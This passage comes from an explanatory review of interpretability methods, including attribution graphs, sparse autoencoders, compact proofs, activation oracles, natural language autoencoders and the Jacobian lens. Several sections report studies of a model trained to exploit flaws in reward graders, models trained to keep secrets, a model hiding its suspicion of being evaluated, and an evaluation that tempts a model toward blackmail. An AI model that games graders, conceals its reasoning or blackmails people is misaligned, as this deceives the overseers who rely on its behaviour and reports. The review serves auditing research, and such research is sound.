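They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the forgetting methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This suggests that neuron labels for a base model will often remain useful after fine-tuning. But the labels aren't enough, because a model can keep nearly all of its old parts and still behave very differently if fine-tuning changes when it uses them.

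### What does abstract agreement buy?

Networks seem to look more alike as descriptions become more abstract. Few neurons match across seeds, the jobs of attention heads are fairly stable, and the same algorithm can describe both clock and pizza networks. These comparisons don't share a scale, so they can't be plotted on one curve. The trend would also appear even if networks had little in common, because a vaguer description leaves fewer details that could differ. For example, describing networks only as performing addition makes all networks that add correctly look the same.

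A better test of a shared description is whether it predicts something about a new network that one couldn't have guessed from the task. The approximate remainder algorithm passes because it predicts how slowly the number of frequencies grows, and the repair of the colour circuit also passes. The description "the model finds the rough size and the last digit" mostly fails, at least until someone uses it to predict errors.

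Simon and colleagues count behaviour shared by many systems as evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible. They compare such a theory to a map, so they would accept the loss of detail. That is reasonable for a theory of average behaviour, but some of the lost detail concerns failures. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its errors were concentrated at particular distances between the two numbers. The abstract algorithm covers the pizza network, but someone who knew only that algorithm would not know which sums to check.

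Researchers have so far converged mostly on what to look for. They can search a new model for circles and induction heads instead of starting from nothing, but they still have to find out which parts perform the task in that model and whether those parts do anything else.

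## How much of a model's behaviour do explanations cover?

The familiar parts that researchers find in a new model may account for little of what it does. How much the parts account for depends on whether researchers want to explain one token of output, one behaviour such as addition, or the model's predictions on all ordinary text. They measure each of these differently, and the same explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

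### Loss recovered

The usual measure for ordinary text starts from the model's loss. Researchers replace the activations at one point in the model with a dictionary's reconstruction of them and see how much the loss rises. They then compare this with the rise from removing the same activations altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

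Suppose a model's loss is 2.0. It rises to 2.4 when a reconstruction replaces the residual stream at one layer, and to 10.0 when that whole residual stream is set to zero. The reconstruction recovers 7.6 of the 8.0 increase caused by zeroing, or 95%, but the remaining 0.4 is a large drop in performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls by roughly 11% with each tenfold increase in training compute. On that trend, the model with the reconstruction performs only as well as one trained with about 1/38 of the compute.

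The score looks high because zeroing the residual stream leaves the later layers with almost nothing to work from. The same rise in loss looks terrible if the part replaced is one the model can nearly do without:

| Part replaced | Loss with it removed | Loss with the reconstruction | Original loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 10.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 95% |
| One MLP layer | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 20% |

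Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore proposed reporting how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one running on the dictionary's reconstructions. Replacing GPT-4's activations at just one layer with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents reduced it to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, although the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss.

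A bigger dictionary would help only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, and the fit was much better when they included some error that remains however large the dictionary gets. With 128 latents active at a time, the formula gives an error of about 23% of the variance for 16 million latents, and about 18% for a dictionary of unlimited size. Gao and colleagues suggested that the remaining error might be noise or some other kind of structure, and the later work described above found that at least part of it is structured.

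In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate on an online forum, one participant estimates that recovering less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance, as measured by loss, would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. Even GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4 on this scale, because so much of the loss depends on basics such as grammar. An explanation that scores 90% might therefore cover only abilities that small, harmless models also have.

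Another participant replies that GPT-4's advantage probably comes from a few crucial places where GPT-3.5 fails, rather than from being slightly better everywhere. An explanation could cover those places well and still have a mediocre average. Even if the explanation is right, the replacement can also disturb the later layers, as ablation does. An average over all tokens therefore can't show how good the explanation is. Measuring the loss only on tokens where the stronger model clearly beats the weaker one would be more informative.

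A dictionary's loss recovered also includes the contribution of latents that nobody understands. Coverage falls further when people replace the latents or heads with their own descriptions, because a more exact explanation can be wrong in more ways. Participants in the debate guess that replacing induction heads with a program that does only what the textbook description says would recover 10% to 20% of the loss. The 77% for GPT-2's copy-suppression head fell to between 30% and 40% when researchers also restricted what the head could use to decide where to attend.

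### Tracing one answer

Attribution graphs set a smaller target, which is to explain why a model produced one token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents.
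2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. The result is called the replacement model.
3. Correct the replacement model for the prompt being studied. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, add the difference back as an "error node". Also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at the values they had in the real model.
4. Work out how much each active latent contributes to each later one. If a latent for Texas has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a latent for saying "Austin", it contributes 1.5.
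5. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the method keeps only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output.
6. Group latents with similar roles, then suppress or swap these groups in the real model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first. The graph contains both routes. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to favour "Austin", but Dallas also connects directly to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model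 answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer.

After step 3, the corrected replacement model gives the same output as the original, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder missed. Coverage therefore depends on how much of the influence on the output comes through error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from latents and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

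On one example prompt, the same graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. We would expect this gap when errors enter at every step. If 80% of the input is explained at each step, a two-step path is 64% explained and a three-step path is 51% explained. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which makes paths longer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37.

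Pruning lowers coverage again. In a graph for a made-up acronym, keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, and keeping 27 gave 0.58. Someone can read 27 nodes in an afternoon, but the smaller graph leaves out over 40% of the important inputs.

### How often do the graphs work?

Without the corrections in step 3, the largest replacement model for a small 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. However, two models can predict the same token through different computations. When the researchers changed an activation in both the original and the corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged substantially over further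 layers.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This estimate of a quarter is a subjective judgement by people who knew the method well. It's still probably the most useful figure for someone deciding whether to use the method, because a graph can score well on the other measures without explaining anything interesting.

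A multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended shows how this happens. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, Haiku answered "B" because a latent for tokens that follow "(b)" was active on the correct option. The graph left out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that depended on the attention patterns, which step 3 had fixed. The researchers had to investigate further to find three latents that seem to mark the correct answer.

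In another case, a user asked for malware in garbled spelling and the model refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this. Coverage may therefore be worst on the strange prompts that people use to get around a model's safeguards.

Other groups soon rebuilt the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for open models. Later that year, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, reviewed what they had learned from it and reported that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. For example, the much smaller Gemma 2 2B also goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and has a shortcut alongside that path. But often there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

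The review also found that improving one measure can make another worse. The researchers further trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The difference between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the new transcoders left slightly more of the computation unexplained.

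The biggest improvement since then is in explaining attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of latents and adds these to the graphs. This works because the dot product a head uses to compare two positions splits into contributions from pairs of latents, one at each position. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the original graphs show only that "Sally" appeared earlier, while a pair of latents can show that the head attended to "Sally" because that word followed the first "Aunt".

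Kamath and colleagues' method makes explanations longer. With about a hundred active latents at each position, there are around 10,000 pairs of latents for every two positions a head compares. The method addresses one main reason why the graphs failed on three quarters of prompts, but it doesn't reduce the error nodes.

### Do dictionaries beat simpler methods?

In early 2025, three groups compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with much simpler methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs mostly did worse. This is a separate question from how much SAEs explain, because a dictionary that leaves a lot unexplained might still be the best tool for a practical task.

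In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen in training. No single SAE latent was enough. A classifier using about 20 latents worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. The reconstruction was therefore missing some of the information the task needed, so choosing better latents couldn't have fixed the problem entirely.

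That was one task, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They chose conditions that might favour SAEs, such as very few training examples or many wrong labels. SAEs performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting concepts and for steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. Asking the model in the prompt to write about the concept worked best. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

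AxBench's steering result depended partly on how it chose latents. It picked them by labels describing the text on which they fire, but a latent that fires on a concept won't necessarily make the model write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) selected latents by their effect on the output instead. This improved steering two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

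SAEs have been more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can't find a concept that researchers haven't thought of. SAE classifiers helped the DeepMind team notice misleading patterns in its training data, which it then removed. The team thought it could have found them in other ways given more time. Removing the patterns slightly favoured the probes, which might otherwise have learned them.

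Lindsey and colleagues give another example, using a transcoder instead of an SAE. They studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the automatic systems that grade its answers. One flaw was that these systems supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues were surprised to find that latents for these flaws were active in every conversation with a user, whatever the topic. The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, but answered "vegetables" when they suppressed the latents.

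The explanations could still be true despite these results, since a correct account of a mechanism may be a poor classifier. But people who defended low coverage by saying that a partial explanation is already useful now have to say what it is useful for. They have a stronger case for finding unexpected things than for detecting or controlling known ones.

### Proving that an explanation is good enough

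The measures so far depend on a sample of text or on the prompts someone chose. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets a much stricter standard, which is to use an explanation to prove how accurate a model is over all possible inputs.

If the number of inputs is finite, one can always prove how accurate a model is by running it on each of them. Such a proof requires no understanding of the model, but it is very long. A good explanation should shorten the proof by showing which cases don't need checking. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the shorter proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation fails, so it guarantees a lower accuracy.

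Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 tiny transformers with one attention head and no MLP layers. Each receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, they were right 99.92% of the time. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the 10 gets 99% of the attention in the sequence 5, 10, 5, 5 but 53% in 9, 10, 9, 9.

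There are about 16.8 million possible sequences. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues used the fact that the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. To go further, they treated all numbers well below the largest as one case and assumed the worst of them. They also replaced the table of attention scores with its one dominant pattern in some versions. The results, averaged over the 151 models, show what each step costs:

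| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The explanation makes the second proof about four million times shorter than the first, with a loss of less than five percentage points. The drop to 70.2% measures how much the researchers had to leave to worst-case assumptions. It doesn't mean that the models fail on 30% of inputs.

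The last row shows how much such assumptions can weaken the guarantee. Two terms in the calculation may depend on the same number, but the cruder method finds the worst value for each term separately, as if the number could be 3 in one term and 60 in the other. Accounting for this shared dependence doubles the guarantee without making the proof longer.

Researchers know of no such fix for most of what an explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and one pattern in the result is about 620 times stronger than the next. Keeping only that pattern causes a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately before multiplying, they had to allow for the worst possible combination of the small errors. The bound on the total error became orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

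Depth makes this worse. Suppose each layer of a model adds an unexplained error of at most 1 and can at most double any error it receives. After ten layers, a proof has to allow for an error of 1,023, even if the errors largely cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, a compact proof would fail even for a model that is well understood in every other respect. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

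*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build proofs from a crosscoder, which uses the same latents for several layers, rather than write each one by hand. The resulting bounds were meaningful for a single MLP layer of a small model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. A large part of the error came from several latents affecting the same neuron at once. Keeping only the strongest latent for each neuron preserved 10% of the performance in an ordinary crosscoder, and about 60% in one trained with a penalty on such overlaps. The penalty should make better bounds possible, though stronger penalties also made the reconstruction worse.

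For vision models, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves the more limited claim that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Testing on sampled images cannot establish this much.

### From one token to all text

In 2026, coverage is best for single tokens. Anyone can produce an attribution graph for a prompt on several open models, but a person still has to interpret it. A later section covers attempts to automate that step. Graphs built from all the neurons would have no error nodes, but Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons made worse graphs than transcoders on every measure they tried. Transluce's later results in favour of neurons make the choice between neurons and transcoders less clear than it seemed in early 2025.

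Explaining many single tokens doesn't explain a behaviour. As the five-team review points out, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. The transcoder can also hide what the cases have in common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. The review adds that transcoders can "shatter" curved features, so that the helix that models use to represent numbers appears in the graphs as a table of separate sums.

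Researchers have had more success when they could list every input. Ameisen and colleagues ran a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections among these latents made sense, whereas many of the strongest connections in the full dictionary were interference. Researchers can also list every input for modular addition and the largest-of-four task. Nobody can list all the ways to ask for something harmful, so for a behaviour such as refusal, researchers can't tell how many cases they have missed.

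Explanations still cover little of what models do across all ordinary text, and the estimates are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues' figure of a tenth of GPT-4's compute is for a dictionary at one layer, and most of its latents are unexamined. Goodfire's neuron descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, but the test covered one neuron at a time and counted only strong activations. Hilton's estimate that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models is a judgement, not a measurement. Barez and colleagues' November 2026 survey still lists incompleteness as an open problem and warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

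Low coverage matters most when a search finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

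## Do the methods keep up as models grow?

Explanations cover little of what today's models do, and the models keep growing. A method can fail to keep up with this growth because it needs too much computing or human labor, or because its explanations become too long for anyone to use. Computing, labor and explanation length don't always increase together, so a method that reduces one may increase another.

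### What would a full dictionary cost?

Researchers first trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small language models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that it did by training three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. One latent fired on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAEs had been trained only on text.

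As the dictionaries grew, more of their latents were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents | Dead | Working latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

Some of the additional latents came from splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Others, such as a group for earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

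Templeton and colleagues then checked hundreds of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept gets its own latent depends mostly on how often the word appears in the training text. A concept had an even chance of getting one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents in the dictionary. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, and dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent.

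By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents, 83 times as many as the largest one had. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in training, the SAE also needs 83 times as much text. Training compute scales with the product of the two, so training an SAE on a single layer would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

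Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They expected that finding them in every layer would take much more computing than training the model, which they called untenable without far more efficient methods. The rule may overstate the problem, because a model doesn't need a separate feature for everything it knows. They note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. But the results for GPT-4 suggest that even an unlimited dictionary would leave some error.

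Several recent releases for open models describe activations in text instead of listing features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, including those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and published their code and trained models. In May 2026, Anthropic released tools that turn the activations of several popular open models into text. These methods take much less compute than building a full dictionary, but they give a different kind of answer.

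### How many mechanisms are there to explain?

Even with unlimited computing power, the explanation might be too long. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a way to estimate how its length grows as models grow. They suppose that a network learns separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a particular fact, and that it either has a skill or doesn't. In their model, some skills are needed far more often than others, and networks learn the common ones first. The chance that predicting a given token requires the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^−(1+α).

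If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network with n skills has

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ n^−α

The left side is the reducible loss, the part that better prediction could remove. Michaud and colleagues measured α as 0.083 for the six smallest models in Pythia, a family of open models.

Suppose a model has a million skills and a reducible loss of 1. To lower the loss to 0.9, it needs 0.9^(−1/0.083) times as many skills, or about 3.6 million. To lower it to 0.5, it needs about 4.2 billion. If each skill is a separate mechanism, even a modest improvement in the model would add millions of mechanisms to explain.

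These numbers depend heavily on α. Michaud and colleagues also estimated it from the inside of a model, by grouping tokens for which training would adjust the weights in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. The sizes of the groups implied an α of about 0.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They considered this roughly compatible with 0.083, but the two values have very different consequences:

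| | α = 0.083 | α = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills needed to cut reducible loss by 10% | 3.6 times as many | 1.6 times as many |
| Skills needed to halve it | 4,200 times as many | 18 times as many |
| Tokens covered by the 1,000 most common skills | 46% | 83% |
| Tokens covered by the million most common | 70% | 97% |

A long but imaginable catalogue of mechanisms would cover nearly everything if the larger value is right, but if the smaller one is, a million explained mechanisms would still leave out 30% of tokens. The evidence doesn't show which value is closer, so the model is more useful for showing what the length of an explanation depends on than for predicting that length.

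The best evidence that networks can work this way comes from an artificial task. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly because the many sudden improvements happened at different times.

Language models fit the theory less well. On most tokens, predictions improve at several model sizes instead of just one. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but gradual learning with no separate skills would look much the same. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates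 how quickly loss falls during training.

If the theory is right, a larger model would keep the skills of a smaller one and add rarer ones, so earlier explanations would still apply. As an earlier section described, the number of neurons a model needs per token grows more slowly than the model, so an explanation of one answer could stay fairly manageable even if the complete set of explanations became too long to be practical.

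### From labels to experiments

Someone also has to interpret what the tools produce. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Labelling the 12 million working latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary would take one person about 100 years of full-time work, at one minute per latent.

Researchers have increasingly used language models for this work. In 2023, GPT-4 labelled every neuron in GPT-2, but most of its labels scored poorly, and stricter tests found many errors even in the best-scoring ones. For Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well passages matched a latent's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). When they looked for latents representing particular concepts, Claude wrote the explanations and a person made the final judgement. By 2026, Goodfire's agents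 were running experiments on neurons before describing them.

This saves time only if people can trust the models that do the checking. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a model to judge whether a description of an activation mentioned that the target model was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97% of them, which is encouraging for a narrow yes-or-no question. The researchers also used an automated grader to judge whole investigation reports, and adjusted its instructions until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. Because they tuned the grader on those reports, the agreement can't show how often it errs on new ones.

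Automatic labelling also leaves the list as long as before. The methods below avoid the list by reading an activation directly.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations in its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen and colleagues make one by further training a copy of the model they want to study. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's processing, they add an activation from the original model to the vector at each placeholder, scaling the activation to match that vector's length.

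The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three types. In the first, the oracle answers questions about hidden instructions the target model received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicts the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The third type needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many of these examples as they like. Training took 90 processor-hours for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 10 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

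The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On a task where models followed coded instructions without revealing them, it scored 59% against 52%. But in one of the three secret-keeping tests, it did worse than a method that doesn't use the internals. One such method is to have the model complete a user's message that begins "The secret is".

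Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracles activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. These answers can't have come from the prompt, so the oracles must have extracted something the model had learned.

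That matters because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. On ordinary questions, its answers would look just as good as those of an oracle that reported what the model had computed. The paper suggests better training data and activations from several layers, but calls these partial fixes.

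Karvonen and colleagues say their oracles often guess wrong and, because nobody trained them to express doubt, answer even when they have little evidence. The question can also suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simpler method, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 points. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

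### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder has no question to lead it. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of active latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the target model, a verbalizer that writes the text and a reconstructor that turns it back into an activation:

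1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many passages, which say what a model reading each passage would probably be thinking about. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from an activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This already explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.
2. The verbalizer writes new descriptions of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one.
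3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reduce its errors.

By the end, the descriptions explain 60% to 80% of the variance. The reward doesn't require them to be true or even readable, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs without the first step produced garbled text. In the finished versions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made rebuilding only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

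The most convincing test investigated a real fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

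They could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description. They then rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

In a third set of tests, the researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. They marked a conversation if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that mentioned a test. They marked 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned the suspicion in its output. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, as expected if it tracks real suspicion. But in an evaluation that tempted the model to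 commit blackmail, the method marked fewer conversations than simply reading the model's words did. The rate is therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects it is being evaluated.

The descriptions contain many false statements, and further training didn't make these less common. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text. Comparing a description with the passage can't show whether its claims about what the model suspects are true, and those are the claims people most want to use.

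The method also takes a lot of computation and produces a lot of text. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 16 processors a day and a half, over six times the processor time needed for the oracle for the much larger Llama. The method then writes about 500 tokens of text for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens, so in practice people read short stretches or give the text to another model.

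### An audit by an agent

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested that last option on the model, described earlier, that had learned to exploit flaws in automatic graders, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The model is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training text included invented documents about a fictional research paper that listed the flaws. The researchers asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find out what was wrong with the model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting the graders, not just that it favored chocolate.

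Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the training data. In a typical run, the agent found an odd recipe, read descriptions of the activations behind it, and noticed phrases such as "known reward model biases". SAEs didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual behaviors but none for the idea that connected them.

The autoencoder was most useful for finding that connection, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It also depended on the choice of layer: an autoencoder trained on a later layer produced no mention of the graders. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, a plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Auditors of an ordinary model won't know in advance which layer to read or whether there is anything to find.

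### The Jacobian lens

The cheapest of these methods needs no second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, the method Shone and Dunlap later used to read neurons. For each layer ℓ, it calculates how a small change in the residual stream h would affect the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

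J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the weights that normally turn the final vector into token scores, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

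The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activation space that a few of these word directions can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, but it strongly affects what the model can report. In one test, they asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. When they swapped only the J-space part of the item's representation for another item's, the new item was among the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory of how information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning.

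Much of what a model does never passes through this space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text wrapped to a fixed width, no character counts appeared in the lens, and swapping the count directions didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the count directly, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The lens would therefore miss the kind of line-break counting that Gurnee and colleagues traced in Haiku.

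The lens is also limited to naming concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Swaps also fail when the original concept was only weakly present. With four kinds of concept, including countries and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swapping numbers worked especially poorly, either because the model handles them elsewhere or because it doesn't represent them along the directions for number words.

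But the lens can't produce a made-up explanation of an activation, because it applies the same fixed calculation every time. It also needs little enough compute for other people to try it. *JLence*, one developer's version, runs on a Mac with models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis, finds that monitoring a model with the lens as it writes adds almost no overhead if the dictionary is small.

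### Is a readout an explanation?

These readers keep up with larger models partly because they leave out what made the older methods hard to scale. An oracle doesn't need a list of features, and it doesn't have to identify which parts of the model produced an answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they give up mechanistic understanding for a simple interface. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as requiring knowledge of its mechanisms, so even an oracle that answered every question correctly would not meet their definition. The oracle would also be a second network, as large as the first, whose workings nobody understands.

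The J-lens comes closer to an explanation, because its directions follow from the model's weights and researchers can swap them to test them. It still leaves out most of the steps. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. This is good evidence of the order in which the model works, but it doesn't show how the model adds or multiplies, so it gives little help in predicting which calculations the model will get wrong.

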